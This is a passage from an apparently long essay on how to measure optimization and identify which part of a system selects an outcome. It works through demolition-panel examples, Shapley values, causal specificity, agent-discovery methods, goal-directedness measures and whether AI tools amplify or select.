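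So it matters what counts as a resource. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) proposed that something is a resource if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. Explosive in the firm's store is a resource by this test, because the firm could put it in any of the buildings. Once a crew has sealed it into building 5, it can't be used anywhere else, so by this test the operator uses almost no resources by firing it. The commenter added that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. A developer whose only goal was to bring down building 5 would have no reason to save explosive.

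Yudkowsky himself agreed that dividing by resources was "very naive". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits out of a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits out of two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. A machine that tests one random candidate per operation can expect to hit a one-in-a-trillion target, which is about 40 bits, after a trillion operations. With two trillion it reaches only 41 bits, because each further bit doubles the number of candidates it has to test. Blind guessing could therefore explain the first mind's result but not the second's.

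He concluded that the method gives an ordering at best, in which the more intelligent of two minds with the same resources is the one that performs better. That leaves many pairs unranked. For example, one operator might hit building 5 every time with a hundred-kilogram charge, while another hits it nine times in ten with fifty kilograms. The method can't rank them, because the first selects more but also uses more explosive. Dividing bits by kilograms would put the less accurate operator ahead, at 0.054 bits per kilogram against 0.03.

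Economists compare unlike resources by their prices, and the economist Robin Hanson asked whether economic measures of productivity could help. Yudkowsky answered that using prices only shifts the problem to whoever sets them, so a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Market prices also cannot measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy itself produces them.

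*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a short summary of the post Yudkowsky had published a day earlier, divides instead by the amount of optimization that somebody had already put into the system. In the secretary's case, whoever compiled the directory matched 50,000 names to 50,000 numbers, and picking the one correct matching out of all the possible ones is a selection of about 708,000 bits. She would have to look up about 45,000 numbers before her own selections added up to that. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar gap with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their optimization once, while the machine has to search again in every game.

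All these ratios compare how well selectors use their means. They don't divide the credit for the fall of building 5 between the operator and the charge, because they count the explosive only as a resource used and can't assign it any credit.

### Replacing one part at a time

A more direct approach is to replace a part with a random one and see how much worse the system does. This requires a score for systems that succeed only some of the time. One option is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely the desired result is with the system than by chance. When the employer and the secretary both do their jobs, Green's telephone rings every time instead of one time in 50,000, so they score log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits.

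1. Replace the employer with somebody who tosses a coin between Brown and Green. The secretary finds whichever number the coin picks, so Green's telephone rings half the time. That is 25,000 times likelier than chance, and log₂ 25,000 = 14.6. The random employer costs 1 bit.
2. Bring the employer back and replace the secretary with somebody who dials any number at random. Green's telephone rings one time in 50,000, which is no better than chance, and log₂ 1 = 0. The random secretary costs 15.6 bits.

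The two losses add up to 16.6 bits, although the pair achieved only 15.6. A random dialler ignores what the employer said, so replacing the secretary with one removes the employer's choice along with her own. The sum therefore counts the employer's bit twice.

Replacement can also give too little credit. Suppose the charge in building 5 has two detonators, either of which can set it off. Swapping one for a dud makes no difference, so each detonator gets no credit, even though the building would stay up if both were duds.

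Even the employer's single bit depends on the scoring method. We could instead average Yudkowsky's bits over many calls, as for the operator who hits switch 5 nine times in ten. If the employer tosses a coin, half the calls reach Green and score 15.6 bits each. The other half reach Brown and score zero, because the employer wants Green and ranks every other number equally low. The average is 7.8 bits, so choosing at random lowers the score by 7.8 bits instead of 1.

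Replacing the operator at the panel with a blind press loses 3 bits. It is less clear what a random charge would be. If the firm draws one from a store in which half are duds, building 5 falls half the time and the loss is 1 bit. If one charge in a hundred is a dud, the loss is about 0.014 bits, and if all are duds, it is infinite. Swapping the new charge for the old one loses nothing, because building 5 comes down either way.

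A manager might want this kind of figure, which measures what the firm would lose by filling one post carelessly while competent people hold the others. The losses for different posts don't have to add up to any particular total, because each calculation assumes that the other posts are filled competently.

### Averaging over the order of joining

Anyone who does want shares that add up has to decide who gets the bit that replacement counts twice. If we start with a random employer and a random secretary, who together score 0 bits, and bring in the competent ones one at a time, the contribution of each depends on who comes first.

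| Who joins first | Employer adds (bits) | Secretary adds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 0 | 15.6 |
| Secretary | 1 | 14.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 15.1 |

An employer who joins first adds nothing, because the person dialling ignores the employer. One who joins after a competent secretary doubles the chance that the call reaches Green, which is worth 1 bit. The last row gives each part's Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could join. Each row of the table adds up to 15.6 bits, so the averages do too.

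The shares depend on which parts are counted. If the directory counts as a third part, the secretary and the directory are each useless without the other. The employer adds one bit only when joining last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and so gets 0.33 bits. The secretary and the directory are equally necessary, so they split the rest at about 7.6 bits each, which is half of what the secretary gets when the directory isn't counted.

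The bit score doesn't work for the panel if the alternative to a live charge is a certain dud, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The probability of success can be the score instead. With a dud charge, an operator brings down building 5 with probability 0. With a live charge, a random switch brings it down with probability 1/8, and a competent operator with probability 1.

| What joins first | Operator adds | Charge adds |
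|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0 | 1 |
| Charge | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | 7/16 | 9/16 |

The charge gets more than half the credit, although it had no influence on which building fell. With n buildings, the operator gets (1 − 1/n)/2 and the charge gets (1 + 1/n)/2. A larger panel narrows the gap but never closes it. The operator's share is 1/4 with two buildings and about 0.499 with eight hundred.

The Shapley value measures how necessary each part is for the result. Without a live charge, building 5 can't fall however well the operator chooses, so the choice adds nothing in the order where the operator comes before the charge. With more switches, a lucky press is rarer, and the operator can become almost as indispensable as the charge. But two indispensable parts share the credit equally, so the operator's share can't exceed half. The value also credits parts that are necessary but choose nothing,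 such as a cable that conducts. If the cable counts as a separate part, the operator's share drops from 7/16 to 7/24, while the charge and the cable get 17/48 each.

The ceiling of one half also depends on what replaces a missing charge. Suppose the replacement is a random charge from the store, where half are duds, and the score is again in bits. A random press with a random charge brings down building 5 one time in sixteen. A competent operator makes this eight times as likely, whether or not the charge is certain to work, and a charge that is certain to work makes it twice as likely, whoever presses the switch. The operator therefore gets 3 bits and the charge gets 1 in either order, so no averaging is needed. With eight hundred switches, the operator would get 9.6 of the 10.6 bits.

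Using ten times as much explosive changes none of these figures, because building 5 falls as often as before. If the score is instead the area of ground cleared at site 5, the operator's credit rises from 437.5 to 4,375 square metres and the charge's from 562.5 to 5,625, but the proportions stay the same. A rule like this suits a consultant and an explosives supplier who have to split a fee that neither could have earned alone, but it is a poor way to find out which of them picked the building.

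### Switches and dials

The philosopher James Woodward explains causal specificity by contrasting a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what the listener hears, and the listener needs both. The switch controls only whether there is any sound, while the dial lets the listener choose among stations. Woodward (2009) connects specificity with David Lewis's notion of "influence", which is roughly the extent to which many different changes in a cause would produce correspondingly different changes in its effect. He also connects it with the ideal of one cause for each effect.

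Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed quantifying this as the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the value of the effect. An intervention sets the cause from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. They tried the measure on a simple model in which a cell makes messenger RNA from DNA.

Interventions matter because two things can vary together without either affecting the other. Suppose the panel has a lamp that shows the number of the switch somebody has just pressed. Observing the lamp gives 3 bits of information about which building falls, but changing its display by hand would not affect the buildings, so interventions on the lamp carry 0 bits. Simoes (2024) warns that ordinary information measures can mislead in this way when there is a hidden common cause, and describes a measure called "causal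 information gain", which was developed for interpreting machine-learning models and inspired by Griffiths and colleagues.

Interventions also handle the case of an operator who has orders to fire building 5 every morning. The observed mutual information is zero, but moving the operator's finger to another switch would bring down another building. If the interventions cover all eight switches equally often, the switches carry 3 bits, whatever the operator's orders.

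If the finger stays on switch 5 and the charge varies instead between live and dud, building 5 either falls or stays up. The charge has only two states, so it carries at most 1 bit, and it carries that much only if live charges and duds are equally common. The switch therefore gets more credit than the charge, whereas the Shapley value on the chance of success gave the charge more.

Biologists draw a similar line between instructive and permissive causes. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers cases in which a simple switch, such as the presence of a particular protein, sets off a complex process, such as the formation of a whole body part. The protein is a permissive cause. Like a live charge, it releases a process whose details depend on something else. Calcott uses measures of this kind to explore whether specificity can explain the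 distinction.

*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) argues that mutual information alone misses part of Woodward's idea. It adds a second measure and uses the two together to separate permissive from instructive causes. One such measure is variation of information, the sum of the uncertainty left about each variable once the other is known. The mutual information between switch and building is 2 bits for a panel with four switches, one for each of four buildings, and also for a panel with eight switches, two for each building. On the first panel, the switch and the building determine each other exactly, so the variation of information is 0. On the second, knowing which building fell still leaves two possible switches, so it is 1 bit.

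### How often each setting occurs

These numbers depend on an assumption about how often the interventions use each setting. Suppose the switch and the charge vary at once, the switch is equally likely to be any of the eight, and the effect is which building falls, if any.

| Share of charges that are live | Bits carried by the switch | Bits carried by live or dud |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0 |
| Nine in ten | 2.7 | 0.47 |
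| Half | 1.5 | 1 |
| One in ten | 0.3 | 0.47 |

The switch carries 3 bits on mornings when the charge works and none when it doesn't, so its average falls with the share of live charges. When fewer than about 29% of charges are live, as for a firm whose supplier mostly sends duds, the condition of the charge becomes a more specific cause of the outcome than the switch.

Griffiths and colleagues accept this dependence and show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states, so anyone who reports a specificity has to report the distribution too. The choice of distribution depends on the purpose. Giving every setting of the switch the same probability measures how much control it offers someone who is free to use it. Using the frequencies in the firm's records measures how much of the past variation in outcomes came from the switch. The two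 figures can differ and both be correct, because they measure different things.

The amount of information in the employer's instruction depends on which names the employer might have given. If the employer might name only Brown or Green, the instruction carries 1 bit about which telephone rings. If the employer might name anybody in the directory, the same words to the same secretary carry 15.6 bits.

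The choice of effect matters as much as the choice of distribution. Suppose the firm stocks charges in ten sizes and the town cares only about how much ground is cleared, not where. If each size clears a different area, the size of the charge carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the area, and the switch carries none. The selector is then whoever orders the explosive, not the operator at the panel.

Specificity measures where someone could intervene to change the outcome, and how finely. It comes closer than efficiency, replacement or the Shapley value to identifying which part chose the target, but it still can't distinguish a part that chooses from one that only transmits the choice. If an electrician sends current down each of the eight cables in turn, the cables carry 3 bits about which building comes down, just as the switches do. Likewise, the electrical signal leaving the secretary's telephone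 carries as many bits about which telephone rings as the number she dials. Unlike the cable, the operator wants building 5 down, and the way to detect this difference is to change what the operator wants and leave the cables alone.

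## Finding the part that tracks the goal

Retargeting means changing the goal that one part holds and checking whether the outcome changes to match. When the operator's goal changes from demolishing building 5 to demolishing building 3, building 3 falls, with no change to the cables or charges. Dovetail's terminology page, *Optimization*, lists retargetability among the measures of strength that apply only when a system contains an optimizer.

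An electrician could also bring down building 3 by secretly swapping the cables from switches 3 and 5. Changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome, so an effect on the outcome isn't enough to identify the part with the goal. An operator who hears about the swap and still wants building 5 to fall will press switch 3 to bring it down. The operator differs from the cables in correcting for changes in the other part, since the cables stay as they are when the operator wants a different building.

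### A gun and a torpedo

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between the present state and an intended one.

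*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition. It rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock does not move towards any particular final state. A gun may serve its user's purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose built in.

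If the target ship turns after the launch, signals from the ship change the torpedo's course, whereas a bullet flies on to where its target used to be. A machine with this kind of feedback can still miss if it overcorrects, because it will swing further and further to either side. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a symptom of damage to the cerebellum. Patients can sit still normally, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

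The paper also describes a healthy person lifting a glass. The person chooses a purpose, and the muscles then contract in the right order without separate commands. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex produces a movement but, the authors argued, not a purpose. In the panel example, the experimenter is like an electrician who sends a current down cable 5. Building 5 falls, but if the cables had been swapped, the wrong building would fall and nothing in the panel would correct the error.

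Another early cybernetics essay, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, holds that "considerations of energy were immaterial" to such systems because the circuit carried information. Yet the 1943 classification first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the output energy, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input or stays outside the object, as with a soaring bird. The classification then divides only active behaviour into purposeful and random.

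This scheme fits the panel badly. If the output is the collapse of a building, the explosive is active and the operator is passive, like the bird, so the scheme has no purposeful category for the operator. Counting only the finger's movement as the output avoids the problem but leaves out the building. The paper does say that its divisions are arbitrary and that many others are possible.

The torpedo also has a more limited purpose than its crew. Suppose the crew chooses one of eight ships, and that ship could be in any of 64 places when the torpedo arrives. Choosing the ship takes 3 bits. A torpedo that runs straight on a random course hits one time in 64, so a homing mechanism that never misses adds 6 bits. As with the employer and the secretary, one selector chooses the target and another finds it. If the crew chooses a different ship, the homing mechanism follows that one just as well.

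### Selection and control

The torpedo never tries several courses before settling on one. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, argues in *Selection vs Control* that discussions of optimization conflate two kinds of process, selection and control. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile.

Selection here means a process that can produce any of the candidates, get feedback on how good each one is, and try again. Only the last choice matters. One example is simulated annealing, a computer method that repeatedly tries small changes to a solution. The simplest case is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others, but it gets only one pass.

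A control process takes a single path. A guided missile, for example, can't fly one course to its end and then try another, and each fin movement affects which courses remain open. The alternatives are counterfactual, so an observer has to specify them before measuring the missile's optimization. For a selection process, the possibilities and the scoring rule are given, so the observer can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate.

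Demski uses "selection" in a much narrower sense than Ashby and the earlier sections do. The operator makes a 3-bit selection in Ashby's sense by pressing switch 5, but is a controller in Demski's terms, because the operator doesn't try all eight switches and keep the best result. The homeostat is harder to classify because it does try one setting after another. Demski counts a gambler choosing among slot machines of unknown quality as a control problem, because every trial has real winnings or losses. Similarly, each bad setting of a homeostat in an aeroplane would roll the plane.

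The two kinds of process often occur together. A chess program can play each game only once, so it is a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through many candidates. Engineers also find good controllers by search, for example by training a neural network on a simulated robot. Demski came to think the distinction is as much between ways of analysing a system as between kinds of system, and wrote that he was still somewhat confused about it.

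His examples also show a limit to retargeting. A typical thermostat has a dial for the target temperature, so anyone can change the goal and the room temperature will follow. A plant achieves complicated results in a complicated environment, but no single part of it seems to represent a target, so there might be nothing a gardener could adjust to give it a different goal.

### Changing how the world responds

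We can test whether a part tracks a goal, without first finding the goal, by changing what the part's actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change that price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change size if somebody fits a wider pipe.

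Their basic example is a mouse between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice on the floor sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Heading right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change heads left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now reverses the mouse's direction three times in four, the mouse should also head left, because it will usually slip right.

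Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes to a variable from changes to its mechanism, the rule that determines how the variable responds to others. Moving the cheese once changes a variable, while changing how often it is on the right changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about this change over many trials. To draw the causal connections, they hold everything fixed except two quantities, vary one, and see whether the other responds.

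For the panel, suppose the operator gets a bonus when building 5 falls. The experimenter can then make four changes, telling the operator about each:

1. Swap the cables from switches 3 and 5. The operator now presses switch 3, so the operator's rule for pressing depends on the wiring.
2. Restore the cables and move the bonus to building 3. The operator presses switch 3 again, so the rule also depends on the bonus.
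3. Pay the same bonus whichever building falls. The operator no longer responds to changes in the wiring, which means that the wiring mattered only as a route to the bonus.
4. Pay the bonus for building 3 again but disconnect all the switches. The operator has no reason to prefer switch 3 any more, so the earlier response to the bonus depended on being able to affect it.

These results identify the press as a decision and the bonus as the utility it serves. The cables fail at the first step because they still carry the current to the same places. A rifle with bent sights fails in the same way, because it keeps shooting to the left while the shooter learns to aim to the right.

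More surprisingly, a homing torpedo fails too. If a mechanic connects its rudder the wrong way round, each signal from the ship turns it further away. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat also fails if its heater starts to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning programs, whose behaviour is fixed after training and would change only if they were trained again in a changed environment. The homeostat does adapt by itself, stepping through new settings when somebody reverses a connection.

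Adapting well to changes requires knowing how actions affect the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, under two assumptions and for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an observer who knows the best behaviour under every mixture of local changes can work out the causal structure behind the utility, including the probabilities. Someone who saw how a perfect operator responded to enough changes could therefore infer the panel's wiring without opening it, but would learn nothing about the bonus from watching a cable.

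The test requires that agents learn about each change, respond optimally to it, and don't switch between equally good options for no reason. Real systems may not meet these requirements. An operator who is tired, or who doesn't believe the electrician, might keep pressing switch 5, and the test would then not distinguish the operator from a cable.

The answer can also depend on how finely one divides the system. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. If actions start to have different effects, the critic's predictions change, and the actor's choices change only because the advice does. The method therefore finds two agents, one that follows the advice and one that tries to predict accurately. If the model leaves out the critic and its advice, the method finds one agent, which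 pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. They warn against a third description, which treats the actor as a mere mechanism and wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

### How well a goal predicts a decision

The adaptation test gives only a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a number instead, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure starts from another of Dennett's ideas, that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a decision.

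MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the actual behaviour, D is a decision with n options, and the sum covers all the decisions. E is the average over what the system actually does. The maximum covers a set of model behaviours π\*, which come from the goal in the following way:

1. Take every level of success that somebody with this goal could achieve, from the worst to the best.
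2. For each level, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of competence.
3. Score each of these models by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual decisions.
4. Keep the best score and subtract what a blind guess would get.

If a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model predicts with 80% probability that it will. The score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

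The maximum score is the sum of log n over the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. For one press of one of eight switches, this is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The operator reaches it by always pressing switch 5 when building 5 is the only acceptable target. Using ten times as much explosive doesn't raise the maximum, because multiplying the utilities by ten leaves the set of models unchanged.

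MEG can also search for the best-fitting goal among all goals that concern a chosen variable. In the table below, that variable is which building falls.

| Behaviour at the panel | Proposed goal | MEG for that goal (bits) | MEG for the best-fitting goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fires building 5 | Building 5 falls | 3 | 3 |
| Always fires building 5 | Any of buildings 5 to 8 falls | 1 | 3 |
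| Misreads the label and always fires building 2 | Building 5 falls | 0.19 | 3 |
| Fires whichever building that morning's order names | Obey the order | 3 | 0 |
| A short circuit always fires building 2 | Obey the order | 0 | 3 |

The first two MEG scores for the proposed goal match Garrabrant's least disturbance, measured from a blind press. The score for the misread label also matches in size but lacks the minus sign, because MEG gives a positive score to behaviour that reliably defeats a goal. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit for "get the cheese". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the behaviour does worse than chance.

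The last two rows show how much the choice of variables matters. Someone who obeys a fresh order every morning brings down each building equally often, so no goal about the buildings alone predicts which button they press. According to the paper, the variables must include the instruction when an agent takes instructions. A short circuit gets 3 bits because the goal "building 2 falls" predicts its behaviour perfectly. Any fixed behaviour is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, according to the paper, and on a working panel the building that falls corresponds exactly to the action.

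"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in a simulated grid of four by ten squares, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent upwards. When the goal region grew from one square to three, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more behaviours now did well. At four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the true one described it better, just as "building 5" fits the operator better than "buildings 5 to 8" in the table.

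MEG can fail to distinguish the cable from the operator. Suppose the operator always presses switch 5, and we treat the current, rather than the press, as the decision. "Building 5 falls" predicts the current perfectly, so the cable scores 3 bits, the same as the operator. This happens because MEG uses actual behaviour, and nothing in the record of ordinary mornings shows that the operator would respond to a swap and the cable wouldn't.

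MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of limitation a problem of distributional shift, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour. They also argue that this earlier method, which MacDermott had worked on, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, so it can find an agent in one drawing of a causal model and none in an equivalent drawing. MEG avoids this problem and can be calculated in practice, although it may take too much computation for large systems.

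### Freezing one part

J. Bostock, in a series of blog posts, suggested another way to use a causal network, which is to compare how sensitive the outcome is to disturbances when part of the network is held fixed and when it can respond. Suppose a fall of 1 °C outdoors cools a room by 0.8 °C if the thermostat is held in its current state, but by only 0.1 °C if it is working. The thermostat makes the room eight times less sensitive to the outdoor temperature, which one could write as log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

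On the panel, the disturbance could be a swap of two cables. The swap changes which building falls if the operator's finger is fixed on switch 5, but not if the operator is free to respond. Holding the charge in building 5 fixed as a live charge makes no difference, because the charge wouldn't have responded to the swap.

The method is less helpful for the room. Freezing the boiler at its current output also makes the room cool by 0.8 °C, because the thermostat's signals then no longer change the heating. The method therefore assigns the same 3 bits to the thermostat, the boiler and the wire between them. Retargeting distinguishes the thermostat from the boiler. Turning the thermostat's dial to 22 °C brings the room to 22 °C on both mild and cold days. Fixing the boiler at a higher output also warms the room, but the temperature then varies with the weather.

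### Drawing the boundary around the whole

If the boiler, wire and thermostat all have to work together, one could stop looking for the optimizing part. The researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. His definition covers the room and its heating together, or the operator, the panel and the buildings together. It does not require a boundary between the optimizer and the things it optimizes. How small the target set has to be is partly a matter of judgement.

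Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint adds that some optimizing systems are redirectable, meaning that their target can be changed. Kenton and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how to use this to find decisions in a causal model, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Their own method avoids this problem by looking at how a part's rule responds to changes elsewhere. The two approaches may suit different purposes. Treating the heating as one system is enough to predict whether the room will stay warm, but changing the temperature requires finding the dial.

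John Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) tries to explain why the boundary around an agent seems to move. Wentworth writes that when he drives, he often identifies with the car rather than with his body, and that a person who loses a limb stops identifying with it. A boundary at the skin also has things crossing it that nobody would call actions, such as air molecules bumping into hair.

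His solution is to consider only what an agent optimizes far away, with many causal steps in between. Most small interactions fade out over that distance, leaving a summary. The summary of the agent's outward effects is its actions. For somebody waiting at the driver's destination, this summary is much the same whether the agent is the driver alone or the driver and the car together, so either boundary will do.

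Requiring goals to concern distant things also rules out a trivial kind of optimization, in which one draws a boundary around a rock and says that it "wants" to do exactly what it does. Wentworth answered that this isn't interesting, because a rock leaves a messy room as it was, whereas a person might tidy it. He conceded that any preference about distant things can be translated into a preference about nearby actions. If the panel works, for example, the operator's wish for building 5 to fall is equivalent to a wish to press switch 5. But many preferences about nearby actions can't be translated into preferences about distant things.

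Adam Shimi, who had first suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter, objected that incompetence can make an agent look as if it had no goal. Another reader noticed that the model had no paths going back and forth between the agent and the environment. A homing torpedo depends on these, because each turn changes the next signal it receives. Wentworth thought such paths would be easy to add.

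### A person, a rock and some buttons

A commenter called aysja asked Wentworth about a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, so that the rock affects distant things, but only because the person reads it. The commenter thought it odd to call the pair an optimizer when the person clearly was one, but also thought it wrong to draw the boundary around the person or the rock alone. Wentworth replied that "this post isn't meant to handle that question". He wrote that the post gave only some necessary conditions and left out another, that the optimization should be robust to changes in the environment. A rock lacks this robustness, which is why it doesn't look like an optimizer.

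In the demolition panel example, suppose a rock with eight numbered faces lies on a bench. A passing lorry shakes it every night so that each face is equally likely to end up on top, and every morning a person brings down the building whose number is on top. The rock's causal specificity for the building is the full 3 bits. Turning the rock by hand from 5 to 3 changes which building falls.

| Part | Purpose built in (1943) | Demski's category | Adapts if its effects change | MEG (bits) |
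|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun that somebody aims at one of eight targets | No | Neither | No | 3 |
| Homing torpedo with eight possible courses | Yes | Control | Only with its designers | 3 |
| Rock with eight faces | No | Neither | No | 0 |
| Person who reads the rock | Yes | Control | Yes | 3 |

The gun scores for the same reason as the cable, since the shooter's goal predicts where the bullet goes as well as it predicts the aim. The rock scores zero because each face comes up equally often, so no goal predicts the face better than chance. If the lorry stopped coming and the rock always showed face 5, the rock would score 3 bits on MEG for the goal "building 5 falls".

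The adaptation test gives a steadier answer. If somebody swaps cables 3 and 5 and tells the person at the panel, a person who wants the fallen building to match the rock will press switch 3 when the rock shows 5. The rock will still show 5 however the panel is wired. The person tracks the goal "match the rock", and turning the rock over doesn't change that goal. To retarget the arrangement, somebody would have to persuade the person to do something else, such as bringing down the building opposite the one on the rock.

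By the definition used so far, though, the rock is a selector, because its state determines which building falls. Nobody in the arrangement prefers building 5 to building 3, so the choice between them serves no goal, like the random numbers that Ashby fed into the homeostat. Here the part that determines the outcome is not the part that pursues a goal.

The result also depends on the person caring about the buildings. Suppose the person habitually presses whatever number the rock shows and would keep doing so after learning that the cables were swapped. Then the person adapts no better than the rock. To find something that would respond to the change, one has to look at whoever set up the arrangement and taught the person the habit, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat and its designers.

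## Whether AI tools are amplifiers or selectors

Suppose the demolition firm connects an AI tool to its panel and replaces the large charge in each building with many small ones, because the order in which they go off affects how the building falls. The operator types the number of a building, and the tool works out a delay for every charge. The building drops onto its own site if the delays are right and topples across the road if they are wrong. A random set of delays works about one time in a million, which we can treat as one in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) to keep the arithmetic simple.

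The operator types 5, and building 5 collapses onto its own site. The operator chose the building with one keystroke but never saw the detonation delays. One could describe the tool as amplifying the operator's choice or as making most of the choice itself. A compromise is to say that the operator chooses the end and the tool chooses the means.

### The instruction steers the result

The argument for calling the tool an amplifier goes like this:

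1. The result follows the instruction. The operator types 5, and building 5 comes down.
2. A different instruction gives a different result. If the operator types 3, building 3 comes down.
3. Whatever retargets the result is the selector.
4. The operator is therefore the selector, and the tool amplifies the operator's choice.

Language models fit the second step well. A model that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant behaves very differently when the opening text changes. By contrast, the Go program AlphaGo plays to win from any position.

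Boaz Barak's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) supports this view by comparing a language model to a forklift. Barak, a computer scientist, writes that he is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kilograms, but that he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. He suggests that intelligence, like strength, can belong to a whole system, and that a language model can lend its intelligence to any agent that has goals, whether a person or another AI.

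But one keystroke leaves most of the result undetermined. If the tool had picked its delays at random, building 5 would still have come down, though almost certainly across the road. The first two steps would also have held, because they test only which building falls, not whether anything else was chosen.

A defender of the argument can answer that the operator didn't care which delays the tool used, as long as they worked. Yudkowsky's measure gives no credit for choosing among equally good results. But the operator did care that the delays worked, and finding any set that works is a one-in-a-million selection. The reply therefore shows that the operator chose the target, but it doesn't rule out selection by the tool. The forklift comparison has the same weakness. A forklift adds force while its driver steers the load the whole way, whereas someone who types one line and gets back a page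 of working code has steered very little of it.

By the third step of the argument, the tool's developer is a selector too. Suppose the developer retrains the tool so that the dust from every demolition drifts north instead of south. The operator types 5 as before, but the result changes. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a question on an online forum, considers defining a tool as something whose goal someone else has set. But its author notes that evolution set people's goals, and doubts that the definition marks any real difference between two machines with the same goal.

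### The result is narrower than the instruction

The argument for calling the tool a selector starts from the number of bits:

1. The instruction names one of eight buildings, so it carries 3 bits.
2. Somebody who picked a building and a set of delays at random would bring down building 5 neatly one time in 2²³, or about eight million. The result is therefore worth 23 bits.
3. By Wentworth's theorem, an instruction can't pass on more bits than it carries.
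4. The tool therefore supplied the other 20 bits.

The second step compares the result with a world that has no working tool. If the baseline instead includes the tool, someone who types in a random number brings down building 5 neatly one time in eight, so the result represents 3 bits of optimization, all from the operator.

A reader of Wentworth's theorem raised an extreme version of this case, in which somebody sends a few lines of code to a remote server and starts a superintelligence that optimizes every aspect of the world. The reader pointed out that this counts as a fairly small amount of optimization by the sender, since the chance of producing those lines at random isn't that small. If the code has 200 characters, each chosen from the 95 on a standard keyboard, it takes about 1,300 bits, which is roughly the selection needed to put each of six packs of cards in a particular order.

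Wentworth agreed, but replied that the code doesn't let the sender pick a target for the superintelligence, which would take more bits. Without them, the sender can only steer the world to where such a system was already likely to take it. If the superintelligence could pursue any of eight equally likely goals, choosing one would take at least 3 bits beyond those needed to start it.

This reply limits what the sender can claim to have chosen, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence chooses nothing. If we put the tool in the baseline, we measure what the person added to a world that already had the tool. We could just as well put the person's instruction in the baseline and measure what the tool added.

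| What chance replaces | What stays the same | Bits in the result |
|---|---|---|
| The building number and the delays | The charges and wiring | 23 |
| The building number | The working tool | 3 |
| The delays | The operator's instruction | 20 |
| The operator, by the firm's usual orders, half of which name building 5 | The working tool | 1 |

A firm needs the second or fourth row to decide whether it can do without the operator, and the third to decide whether to keep paying for the tool. The 3 bits and the 20 bits add up to 23 here because a tool with random delays would still fire the charges in the right building. If the number had no effect on the tool either, the two shares would overlap, as they did for the employer and the secretary.

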